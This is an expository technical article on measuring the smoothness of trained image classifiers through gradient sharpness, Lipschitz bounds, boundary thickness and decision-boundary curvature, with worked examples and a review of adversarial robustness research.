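# Decision-boundary curvature and gradient sharpness as measures of how smooth a trained classifier is

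## What it means for a trained classifier to be smooth

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network correctly classifies nearly all of a large set of labelled examples. The trained network divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. Loosely speaking, the network is smooth if a small change to its input makes only a small change to its output. Researchers have long suspected that smoother networks make fewer mistakes on new images and are harder to fool with deliberately altered ones.

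That loose description could refer to several different measurements. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, called neural network smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". A network with only two classes is enough to introduce the terms needed to separate its meanings.

### Scores, boundary and margin

Suppose a network classifies colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, as cats or dogs. Images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset used in much of this research, have this size. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an image x is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in 3,072-dimensional space. For each image, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

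The logit difference F(x) is the cat score minus the dog score. The network answers "cat" when F is positive and "dog" when F is negative. The probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−F)), which is 50% at F = 0 and about 95% at F = 3. The decision boundary is the set of images with F = 0. A network with more classes has one such difference for every pair of classes, and its boundary consists of the inputs where the two highest scores are equal. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, subtract the score of a wrong class from the score of the correct one, so F is positive when the correct class has the higher score.

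Two kinds of derivative describe how F behaves around an image. The input gradient ∇F is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, and each number gives the rate at which F rises as that value rises, with the weights held fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which F climbs fastest, and its size is the gradient sharpness. The input Hessian H is a square table of second derivatives, with more than nine million entries for an image this small, and it records how the gradient itself changes from place to place. For a small change r to the image,

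F(x + r) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·r + ½ rᵀH(x)r.

The input margin is the distance from an image to the nearest point of the decision boundary. If F were linear in the pixels, H would be zero everywhere and the margin would equal |F(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. Real networks have no such formula, so researchers estimate the margin by searching for the nearest boundary point.

Training minimizes a related function, the loss, which is large when the network does badly. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a photograph of a cat, this equals log(1 + e^(−F)), so the loss also has a gradient and a Hessian with respect to the inputs, which differ from those of F.

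A network with a low loss on its training images may have a higher loss on other images. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data from the same source. A network that classifies 100% of its training photographs correctly and 95% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the gap in the same way, but with loss instead of accuracy.

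### Small changes that cause errors

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network can be accurate on new images without being stable around each of them. The paper spelled out the natural assumption that, because a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows, the network should give close neighbours the same class. For each image, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer, and in every network they studied they always found one that was hard to see. Choosing the change by search mattered more than its size. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified.

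An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier err. Setting a limit on the change requires a way to measure its size. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the limits at 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in l∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Digital images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not equally strict. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values in an image by the full l∞ limit has an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit.

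Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack with a specified maximum size. Ideally, the attack would be perfect, and an image would count only if the network classified it correctly and its margin, in the chosen norm, exceeded the maximum size. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers attack each image and count those the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would cause errors, so the measured accuracy can be too high but not too low. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that one can also report the average margin over the test images, which doesn't require choosing a maximum size.

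The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its l∞ form starts at a random point within the limit, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result falls outside the limit, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted image. It then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process from there.

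Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the program perturbs the images to raise the current network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues write this as minimising, over the weights, the average of the maximum loss that perturbations within the limit can produce.

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because PGD had made weak defences look strong when its step size was poor or the network masked its gradients. Gradient masking means that the input gradients are too small or too erratic to guide an attack, although adversarial inputs lie nearby. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. The attacks are two versions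 of PGD that set their own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 networks, it was more than ten percentage points lower.

The robust accuracies in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) also come from AutoAttack. Across 98 CIFAR-10 networks built to resist l∞ perturbations of 8/255, mean accuracy was 87.5% on unaltered images and 53.4% under attack. The most robust network reached 93.6% and 75.28%, respectively. Networks trained in the ordinary way typically have very low robust accuracy, even when they are highly accurate on unaltered images.

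### Four quantities that share a name

People call a network smooth, or sharp, on the strength of four different measurements.

| Quantity | What is differentiated | With respect to | At which points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sharpness | A logit, F, the class probabilities or the loss, once | The input, with fixed weights | Usually test images |
| Curvature of the loss over the inputs | The loss, twice | The input, with fixed weights | Usually test images |
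| Boundary curvature | F, once and twice | The input, with fixed weights | Points on the boundary, where F = 0 |
| Weight sharpness | The training loss, twice; or its rise under small weight changes, with no derivative | The weights, with fixed images | The trained weights, using training images |

Gradient sharpness measures how steeply a classifier's output changes with its input. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) took the derivative of every class probability with respect to every pixel value, calculated the square root of the sum of their squares, and averaged the result over test images. Sharpness depends a good deal on which function is differentiated. In the two-class network, the gradient of the cat probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of F, so if the slope of F is the same at both points, p is about 38 times steeper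 at the boundary than at an image with F = 5.

How smooth a classifier appears also depends on the points at which it is measured. Novak and colleagues compare the functions x³ sin(x) and x. Over a wide range the first looks far more complicated, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is nearly constant while the second still slopes. Similarly, a network's output can change little near real photographs but erratically in parts of the input space that contain none.

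The curvature of the loss is how quickly its slope changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured it using the eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian, which give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. They averaged these over 100 test images and stressed that they took the Hessian over inputs, not weights.

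Boundary curvature describes how the decision boundary bends at each point. The principal curvatures are the amounts of bending along the perpendicular directions in which the bending takes its extreme values. The boundary of the cat and dog network has 3,071 of them at each point. A principal curvature of 0.5 means that the boundary follows a circle of radius 2 in that direction, and zero means that it runs straight. Calculating the principal curvatures takes both the gradient and the Hessian of F.

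A linear classifier, with F(x) = w·x + b for a fixed list of numbers w, shows that steepness, boundary curvature and loss curvature can differ greatly. Its steepness is the length of w at every image, and its boundary is flat. The loss still bends over the inputs because it is a curved function of F. Its Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, which is largest at the boundary and shrinks as the classifier grows more confident. Multiplying both scores by ten would make F ten times steeper without moving the boundary.

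Weight sharpness describes how the loss changes when the weights change and the images stay fixed. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) explains that training methods aimed at low weight sharpness minimise the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights. Worst-case sharpness is this highest loss minus the loss at the current weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, also define an average-case version, the mean rise in loss under random changes to the weights.

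### Why smooth classifiers looked promising

The argument that smoother classifiers are more accurate on new data starts from a preference for simple explanations. If two functions fit the training images equally well, the smoother one seems the safer guess because, as *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) puts it, a picture of a dog remains a picture of a dog when a few pixels change. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that a function with small gradients changes slowly, so it should give nearly the same, correct output for a new image that is close to a training image. The size of this benefit depends on how often a new photograph has a close neighbour in the training set. A classifier can also be too smooth. Rosca and colleagues note that a constant function is very smooth but not very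 useful.

A limit on how fast F can change guarantees a minimum resistance to attack. Suppose F never changes by more than K per unit of distance, a property known as Lipschitz continuity. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified image x has to bring F down to zero, which takes a perturbation of length at least F(x)/K. If F(x) = 3 and K = 2, no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can succeed. The guarantee depends on the ratio rather than on K alone, because rescaling the scores multiplies F(x) and K by the same factor.

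Curvature matters because a gradient gives the slope only at the image itself. Suppose F is 2 at the image and has a slope of −1 in some direction. If F falls in a straight line, it reaches zero after 2 units. If it also bends downward with a constant second derivative of −1, it reaches zero after about 1.24 units. On this basis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed that low curvature is a cause of robustness rather than a by-product of adversarial training.

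By contrast, in the earlier paper *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) blamed adversarial perturbations on networks being too linear. Their clearest example was a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved each pixel by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. The change is visible, but the digits remain readable because they are almost pure black and white. Each pixel's change has only a small effect on F, but the effects all push F the same way and add up over hundreds of pixels.

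The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different cases. The argument from curvature is about the effect of bending F while its value and gradient stay fixed. In the classifier of 3s and 7s, F had no curvature but was too steep for its scores. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note in a footnote that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier at a given image depends on the distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. The hypothesis that smooth classifiers resist attack is therefore a claim that training methods which flatten a network, or make it less steep, also move its boundary away from the data.

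## Gradient sharpness: how steeply the output changes with the input

Measuring gradient sharpness takes little compute because it uses the same procedure that trains the network. During training, the software runs an image forward through the layers, stores the intermediate values, and works backward from the loss to find how fast the loss changes with each weight. To measure gradient sharpness, the software holds the weights fixed and continues the backward pass to the pixels.

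For example, a network with two inputs might have two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a logit difference F = 3a − b − 1. At the input (1, 1), a is 1, b is 0 and F is 2. The backward pass starts at the output, where F rises by 3 per unit of a and falls by 1 per unit of b. Neuron b is off at this input, so small changes to x₁ and x₂ don't affect F through it. Neuron a rises by 2 per unit of x₁ and falls by 1 per unit of x₂. Multiplying these rates by 3 gives the input gradient (6, −3), which has a length of about 6.7. In a deep network, the backward pass repeats this multiplication layer by layer, and a single pass gives all 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image.

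### The function, the norm and the points

The backward pass can start from any single number that the network computes, and many researchers start from the loss. In the two-class network, the gradient of the loss for a photograph of a cat is −(1 − p)∇F, where p is the probability of "cat". The factor 1 − p is 0.5 at the boundary but only 0.0067 at F = 5, so the loss gradient depends on both the slope of F and the network's confidence. The same is true with more classes, because the loss gradient is then a sum of the gradients of the logit differences between the correct class and each wrong class, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes.

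In *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018) preferred the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit to the loss. This difference is zero exactly at the decision boundary, and it still varies visibly in regions where the loss is too low to show up on a plot. A single logit is a worse choice than either, because adding the same function of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient but leaves all the probabilities and predicted classes unchanged.

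The Jacobian is a matrix whose rows are the gradients of each class's output, and computing it usually takes one backward pass per row. Its size can be measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which Novak and colleagues used, or by the spectral norm, which is the fastest rate at which the output vector can change per unit of l2 distance. For ten classes, the first measure can be up to √10, or about 3.2, times the second. Full Jacobians require a lot of computation on large problems. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, calculated that covering the ImageNet training set would take about 1.2 million Jacobians of 1,000 by 150,528 entries. Doing this for a single set of weights would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used a subset of the images.

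The norm used to measure the gradient should depend on the norm that limits the attack. Let g be the gradient of F, and suppose an attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε. To first order, changing value i by rᵢ changes F by gᵢrᵢ. The attacker therefore lowers F most by moving each value by ε, opposite to the sign of gᵢ, which reduces F by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, the l1 norm of the gradient. Under an l2 limit of ε, the best change points directly against the gradient and reduces F by ε times the gradient's l2 norm. In general, an lp limit on the input pairs with the lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

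Measuring the gradient with the wrong norm can hide large differences between networks. Suppose one network's gradient has 3,072 entries of 0.01, and another's has one entry of 0.554 and zeros elsewhere. Both have an l2 norm of 0.554, but their l1 norms are 30.7 and 0.554. An attack with an l∞ limit of 8/255 can therefore lower F by about 0.96 in the first network but only 0.017 in the second. The gradient's size also depends on the input's units. The derivative with respect to a pixel value between 0 and 1 is 255 times the derivative with respect to the same value stored as an integer from 0 to 255.

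Averaging over test images gives the typical slope where the data lie. Measuring at boundary points gives the slope where the network's answer changes, but those points must be found first. A common method is to attack an image until the answer flips, then repeatedly halve the segment between the original and altered images until F is nearly zero. In the two-class network, the loss gradient at such a point is always half the size of ∇F, so confidence no longer distorts it. Far from the boundary, confidence can shrink the loss gradient until it no longer measures the slope. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) found that the computer rounded many loss gradients to zero after very long training.

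*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports the l1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input, averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images. For Swin-B, a transformer image classifier, the average was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37.4 after adversarial training. For ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the averages were 3,013 and 56.8. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average was 11.0 for images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 75.9 for images where it succeeded.

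Confidence explains some of the split, so the split is weaker evidence than it looks that gradients pick out the vulnerable images. The network classified 76.9% of the images correctly before the attack and 59.3% after it, so more than half of the images counted as successful attacks were already misclassified. The weights in the loss gradient add up to at least 0.5 on a misclassified image, because the probability of the correct class is at most one half, but they add up to almost zero on a confidently correct image. The loss gradient would therefore differ between the two groups even if the logit differences were equally steep in both.

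### From steepness to distance

A gradient becomes an estimate of the input margin when it is combined with the score. Near an image x, F(x + r) is approximately F(x) + ∇F(x)·r. Setting this to zero gives a flat approximation to the boundary, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it runs along the gradient:

r = −F(x)∇F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖².

The first-order estimate of the margin at x is |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖, with the l2 norm of the gradient for an l2 margin and the l1 norm for an l∞ margin. In the two-neuron network above, F is 2 at (1, 1), so the estimates are 2/6.7, or about 0.30, in l2 and 2/9, or about 0.22, in l∞. Both are exact because neither neuron switches on or off within those distances, so F is linear there.

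The distance estimate |F|/‖∇F‖ is inaccurate when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. Take F(x) = c(‖x‖² − 4) in two dimensions, where c is a positive constant. The boundary is a circle of radius 2 around the origin. At (1, 0), F is −3c and the gradient is (2c, 0), so the estimate is 3c/2c = 1.5, but the true distance is 1. After moving a distance t outward from this point, F equals c(−3 + 2t + t²). The estimate is too large because it omits the t² term, which comes from the second derivative and makes F rise faster. At (3, 0), outside the circle, the estimate is too small. F is 5c and the gradient has length 6c, so the estimate is about 0.83, although the true distance is again 1. At the origin the gradient is zero, so the estimate is infinite, although the true distance is 2.

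This error comes from the curvature of F rather than that of the boundary. The function ‖x‖ − 2 has the same circular boundary, but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the origin, so its first-order estimate is exact from both (1, 0) and (3, 0). Repeating the calculation from each new point removes most of the error for F. Starting from (1, 0), the first step lands at (2.5, 0), the second at (2.05, 0) and the third within 0.001 of the circle.

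Steepness alone is a poor basis for comparing networks, because raising the constant c from 1 to 10 multiplies every score by ten but leaves each point on the same side of the circle. The table covers the case where the network's answer at (1, 0) is correct.

| Quantity | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| F at (1, 0) | −3 | −30 |
| Length of ∇F at (1, 0) | 2 | 20 |
| Length of the loss gradient at (1, 0) | 0.095 | 0.0000000000019 |
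| Length of the loss gradient at (2, 0), on the boundary | 2 | 20 |
| First-order margin estimate from (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| True margin at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature of the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Depending on which function's gradient is measured and at which point, the classifier with c = 10 looks either ten times steeper than the other or about 50 billion times flatter. But the two classifiers predict the same class for every input and have the same margins, so a perfect attack would fool them equally often.

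Real networks differ in scale because they reach different levels of confidence. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy, so longer training tends to push the scores up. Methods that keep the weights small hold the scores down. Khromov and Singh measured the largest Jacobian norm over the training set for a fully connected network with layers of 256 neurons, trained on a small dataset modelled on handwritten digits. The norm was 63 times as large at the end of training as at the start. Growing scores cannot fully explain this, because Khromov and Singh saw a similar rise with squared error, which penalises scores for overshooting their targets.

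A lower average gradient may therefore mean only that a network is less confident. Dividing each network's scores by their average size removes differences in overall scale. The first-order estimate removes them separately for each image, because any constant factor cancels. Rescaling that varies with the input can still change the estimate. For example, ‖x‖² − 4 and ‖x‖ − 2 have the same boundary but give different estimates.

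### Lipschitz constants

The margin is guaranteed to be at least F(x)/K only if K is an upper limit on how fast F can change. The smallest K that holds over the whole input space is the global Lipschitz constant of F, which for a differentiable F is the largest gradient norm anywhere in that space. A local Lipschitz constant is the smallest K that holds within a limited region, such as all inputs within a given distance of one photograph.

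The circle example has no finite global constant, because its gradient has length 2c‖x‖, which grows without limit. Within a distance of 1 from (1, 0), F is steepest at (2, 0), so the local constant is 4c. An attacker has to change F by 3c, which requires moving the input at least 3c/(4c) = 0.75. This guaranteed distance is below the true margin of 1, as it must be, while the first-order estimate of 1.5 is above it. Some modern networks also lack a finite global constant. Luo and colleagues note that standard self-attention, the central operation in transformers, usually has none because its steepness grows with the size of its inputs.

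Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works for every network. Researchers instead compute lower or upper bounds on it.

The lower bound is the largest gradient norm found across many sampled inputs. The sample may miss the steepest point, so the true constant is equal or higher. CLEVER, a method that Luo and colleagues describe, samples gradients around an image and fits a statistical distribution to the largest values to estimate the true maximum. Because this is only an estimate, a margin calculated from it is not guaranteed.

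The upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer with weight matrix W can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of W's spectral norm, and ReLU never increases distances, so the whole network can stretch them by at most the product. Each norm is easy to compute by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose until its direction converges to the one W stretches most. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) call the product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but warn that it can be far too high.

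The product is calculated as if every layer were at its worst case at once. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the two factors is a million, but y is never negative, so z is zero for every x and the true constant is zero. The paper also proves that any ReLU network has an exact equivalent with an arbitrarily large product. Dividing the weights into a neuron by a positive number and multiplying the weights out of it by the same number can inflate the product without changing the network's function. This second rescaling problem is separate from the size of the scores, and dividing the final logits by a constant does not fix it.

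The product is much looser for some networks than for others. Kuang and colleagues cite measurements in which it was too high by factors ranging from a hundred to more than 10²⁰. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest sampled Jacobian norm. The gap is much smaller for small networks. Kuang and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer on handwritten digits and obtained a product of 26.78. Choosing the best rescaling of the neurons reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, an algorithm that also uses the limits on each neuron's slope, took almost five minutes and gave 17.88.

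Syed and Hu tightened the bounds from a faster variant of that algorithm, which avoids its most computationally intensive steps. On a digit classifier of the same depth and width, their best bound was 17.32, compared with 18.79 from the earlier method. They still describe a trade-off between tightness and speed for large networks.

Restricting the region of inputs tightens the upper bound more. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) calculates how steep each neuron can be for inputs within a given distance of one point, then combines those limits layer by layer. When the region is small enough, the resulting bound is close to the Jacobian norm at its centre. The bound applies only inside the region, so it can certify an image against an attack only if the region contains every perturbed image the attack allows.

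The lower bound may be closer to the truth for inputs that resemble the data. Khromov and Singh tested this on a two-dimensional problem, where a million sample points could cover the whole input region. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over the full sample, while the product bound was 389.1. The steepest places lay near the decision boundary, which in this problem ran close to the training data. For a ResNet-18, they looked for steeper inputs by mixing the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms. This raised the norms by less than a factor of two. Mixing images is a weaker test than searching directly for the steepest point, so a large underestimate is less likely but still possible.

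The product is too loose to be a useful measurement of an ordinary network, but it can still work as a constraint during training. Kuang and colleagues replaced ReLU with paired sine and cosine functions, which are never flat at the same point, and trained their networks to keep the product below a chosen limit. At most of the limits they tested for classification, these networks reached a lower cross-entropy than networks built with more elaborate bounds.

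### Boundary thickness

Lipschitz constants depend on the steepest point in a region. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) instead measured steepness over a finite distance across the boundary. They start with a training image that the network assigns to class i, choose another class j at random, and attack the image until the network assigns it to j. They then track the probability of i minus the probability of j along the straight line between the original and attacked images. Boundary thickness is the average length, over many images, of the part of the line where this difference lies between two chosen levels.

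The main experiments used levels of 0 and 0.75 and a 20-step PGD attack with an l2 limit of 1. For a two-class network, a difference of 0.75 between the class probabilities means the more likely class has a probability of 87.5%, or F = 1.95. The thickness is then the distance over which F rises from 0 to 1.95, which for a linear classifier is 1.95 divided by the length of the gradient. A steeper classifier has a thinner boundary. Because thickness is measured over a distance, a very small gradient at the starting image doesn't distort it the way it distorts the average loss gradient.

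Yang and colleagues measured boundary thickness in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. Boundaries were thinnest without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They were thicker with standard weight decay and thickest with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and the matching blends of their labels. Boundaries became thinner each time the training schedule cut the learning rate. Among adversarially trained versions of one network, those with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy.

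Yang and colleagues compared thickness with the margin, a closely related measure. If the levels are 0 and 1 and the line ends at the nearest boundary point, the length that counts towards thickness equals the input margin. In the experiments, thickness separated the more robust networks from the less robust ones, while their estimate of the margin did not. They could not compute the true margin and approximated it along the direction of an attack, so the comparison shows only that this approximation worked poorly.

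Thickness also depends on the scale of the scores. In the circle example, the thickness along the line from (1, 0) through the boundary is 0.57 for c = 1 and 0.05 for c = 10, although the two classifiers have the same boundary. Weight decay and mixup discourage extreme confidence, so they could thicken a boundary without moving it. To separate the effect of lower confidence from that of a change in the boundary's position, an experimenter would have to rescale the networks to similar confidence before measuring thickness.

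## Curvature of the decision boundary as a surface

Boundary curvature depends only on the set of inputs where F = 0, so unlike gradient sharpness, it doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. Measuring it is harder because it requires finding a point on the boundary and computing the second derivatives of F there.

### Finding a boundary point

The measurement starts from a correctly classified image x and uses an attack and a line search to find a point z on the decision boundary. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, used DeepFool, an attack that takes first-order steps towards the boundary until the predicted class changes.

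Paiton and colleagues searched for boundary points by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the reciprocal of the loss, which favours short perturbations that raise the loss. They required the network to misclassify the result and every pixel value to stay between 0 and 1. After finding one perturbation, they looked for another at right angles to it, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. The first should lead to the nearest boundary point, and the later ones to points farther away. They then used a binary search to find more boundary points in directions that mix these perturbations.

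The shortest line from x to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so at the nearest boundary point the perturbation should be parallel to ∇F. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore use the smallest perturbation they can find to approximate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A large angle between the perturbation and ∇F shows that the search stopped too early or ran into the limits on pixel values. A small angle is weaker evidence of success, because the line also meets the boundary at a right angle at points that are only locally nearest. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that common attacks can get stuck at such points.

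### From derivatives to principal curvatures

The gradient of F at z is perpendicular to the boundary. If F is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, the gradient points to the side where x lies. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the unit normal, u = ∇F/‖∇F‖. The directions perpendicular to u are tangent to the boundary. If the input has n values, there are n − 1 independent tangent directions.

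Suppose a small step from z has a tangent part t and moves a distance h along u. To leading order, F changes by ‖∇F‖h + ½tᵀHt, where H is the Hessian of F at z. F stays at zero if

h = −tᵀHt/(2‖∇F‖).

This equation describes how far the boundary rises above or falls below its tangent plane. Along a unit tangent vector v, the boundary's curvature is vᵀHv/‖∇F‖, up to sign. Multiplying F by a positive constant scales H and ∇F equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

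The matrix P = I − uuᵀ removes the normal part of any vector and keeps the tangent part. It turns the expression for one direction into the level-set formula, which covers all of them:

PHP/‖∇F‖.

The vector u is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue zero, because P removes u. The other n − 1 eigenvectors are the principal directions, and their eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, up to a choice of sign. Once the sign is chosen, the matrix restricted to the tangent directions is the shape operator, which gives the rate at which the unit normal turns as a point moves along the boundary. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) defines the same curvatures by slicing the boundary with a plane that contains the normal and one principal direction. The slice is a curve, and its curvature at z is the principal curvature in that direction.

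As an example of these steps, let a classifier with three inputs have F(x) = 2x₃ + 3x₃² − x₁² + ½x₂², and let the correctly classified input be (0, 0, 0.5), where F is 1.75. The nearest boundary point is the origin. The gradient there is (0, 0, 2), so x₃ is the normal direction, and x₁ and x₂ are tangent. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries −2, 1 and 6. The projection removes the 6, and dividing by the gradient's length of 2 gives curvatures of −1 along x₁ and 0.5 along x₂.

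The largest second derivative, 6, does not affect the curvature of the boundary at this point, because it measures only how fast the slope of F changes along the normal.

These calculations assume that F has useful second derivatives. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so Paiton and colleagues measured networks that use ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

### Sign, radius and mean curvature

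Paiton and colleagues call the curvature positive where the boundary bends towards the input, curving around it like a bowl. If F is the correct score minus the other score, this convention puts a minus sign in front of the level-set formula. The principal curvatures in the example become 1 along x₁ and −0.5 along x₂. Near the origin, the boundary follows x₃ ≈ ½x₁² − ¼x₂², so it bends towards the input along x₁ and away from it along x₂.

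Positive curvature brings the boundary closer in directions other than the shortest one. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 2 around the origin, and the input is at (1, 0). The shortest path to the boundary has length 1, but a straight path at right angles to it also reaches the circle, after a distance of √3, or about 1.73. If the boundary were a straight line at the same distance from the input, that second path would never meet it. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) uses this effect to explain why a single small perturbation can fool a network on many images. The paper argues that such perturbations exist when the boundary has positive curvature in the same directions near many inputs.

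The radius of curvature is 1 divided by the absolute value of the principal curvature, so the three-input example has radii of 1 and 2. Paiton and colleagues point out that where the curvature is positive at the nearest boundary point, the radius must be at least the distance from that point to the input. With a smaller radius, the sides of the bowl would be closer to the input than its bottom. The example meets this condition, since the distance is 0.5 and the radius along x₁ is 1.

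Curvature has units of 1 divided by distance, so it depends on the scale of the pixel values. A curvature of 0.5 for values between 0 and 1 becomes about 0.002 for values between 0 and 255. Multiplying the curvature by the input margin removes the units. A product close to zero means the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the margin.

The sign of the curvature depends on which score comes first in F, and authors have not handled it consistently. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) describes positive curvature as bending towards the gradient. But its formula has no minus sign, and for F = x·x it gives a positive value on a sphere, which bends away from the gradient.

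Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, used the sign of the average curvature to detect adversarial images. According to their text, the boundary near an unaltered image bows away from it on average, so the average curvature is negative. A small adversarial perturbation moves the image just across the boundary, and from that side the same piece of surface has positive curvature. For two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, the sign correctly identified between 93% and 97% of both the original and the adversarial images. The table of results reverses the signs, with positive curvature for the originals. Comparing signs between papers therefore requires checking the order of the scores in F, whether there is a minus sign, and which side of the boundary the input is on.

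Mean curvature is the average of the n − 1 principal curvatures. In the three-input example it is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. Bending in opposite directions cancels, so a saddle with curvatures of 10 and −10 has a mean curvature of zero, the same as a flat plane. In high dimensions, a few strongly curved directions also have little effect on the average when thousands of others are flat. If one of the 3,071 principal curvatures at a CIFAR-10 boundary point is 1 and the rest are zero, the mean is about 0.0003.

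Trained networks come close to this case. Fawzi and colleagues measured all the principal curvatures of LeNet and NiN at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. Most were approximately zero, while a few were clearly positive or negative, with more weight on the negative side. Moosavi Dezfooli, a co-author, used this result to reconcile two earlier findings that seemed to conflict: the effect of random noise had suggested that network boundaries were nearly flat, while the existence of universal perturbations had suggested that they were strongly curved. The findings are compatible because random noise lies mostly in the flat directions and universal perturbations lie in the curved ones.

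The mean can be estimated without computing each principal curvature. Fawzi and colleagues drew random unit vectors v, computed vᵀPHPv/‖∇F‖ for each, and averaged the results. This uses only products of H with vectors, so they never had to build the matrix. Vectors drawn from the whole input space give the sum of the principal curvatures divided by n rather than n − 1, because the normal direction contributes a zero. The difference is negligible in 3,072 dimensions but large in three.

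### The boundary as a graph

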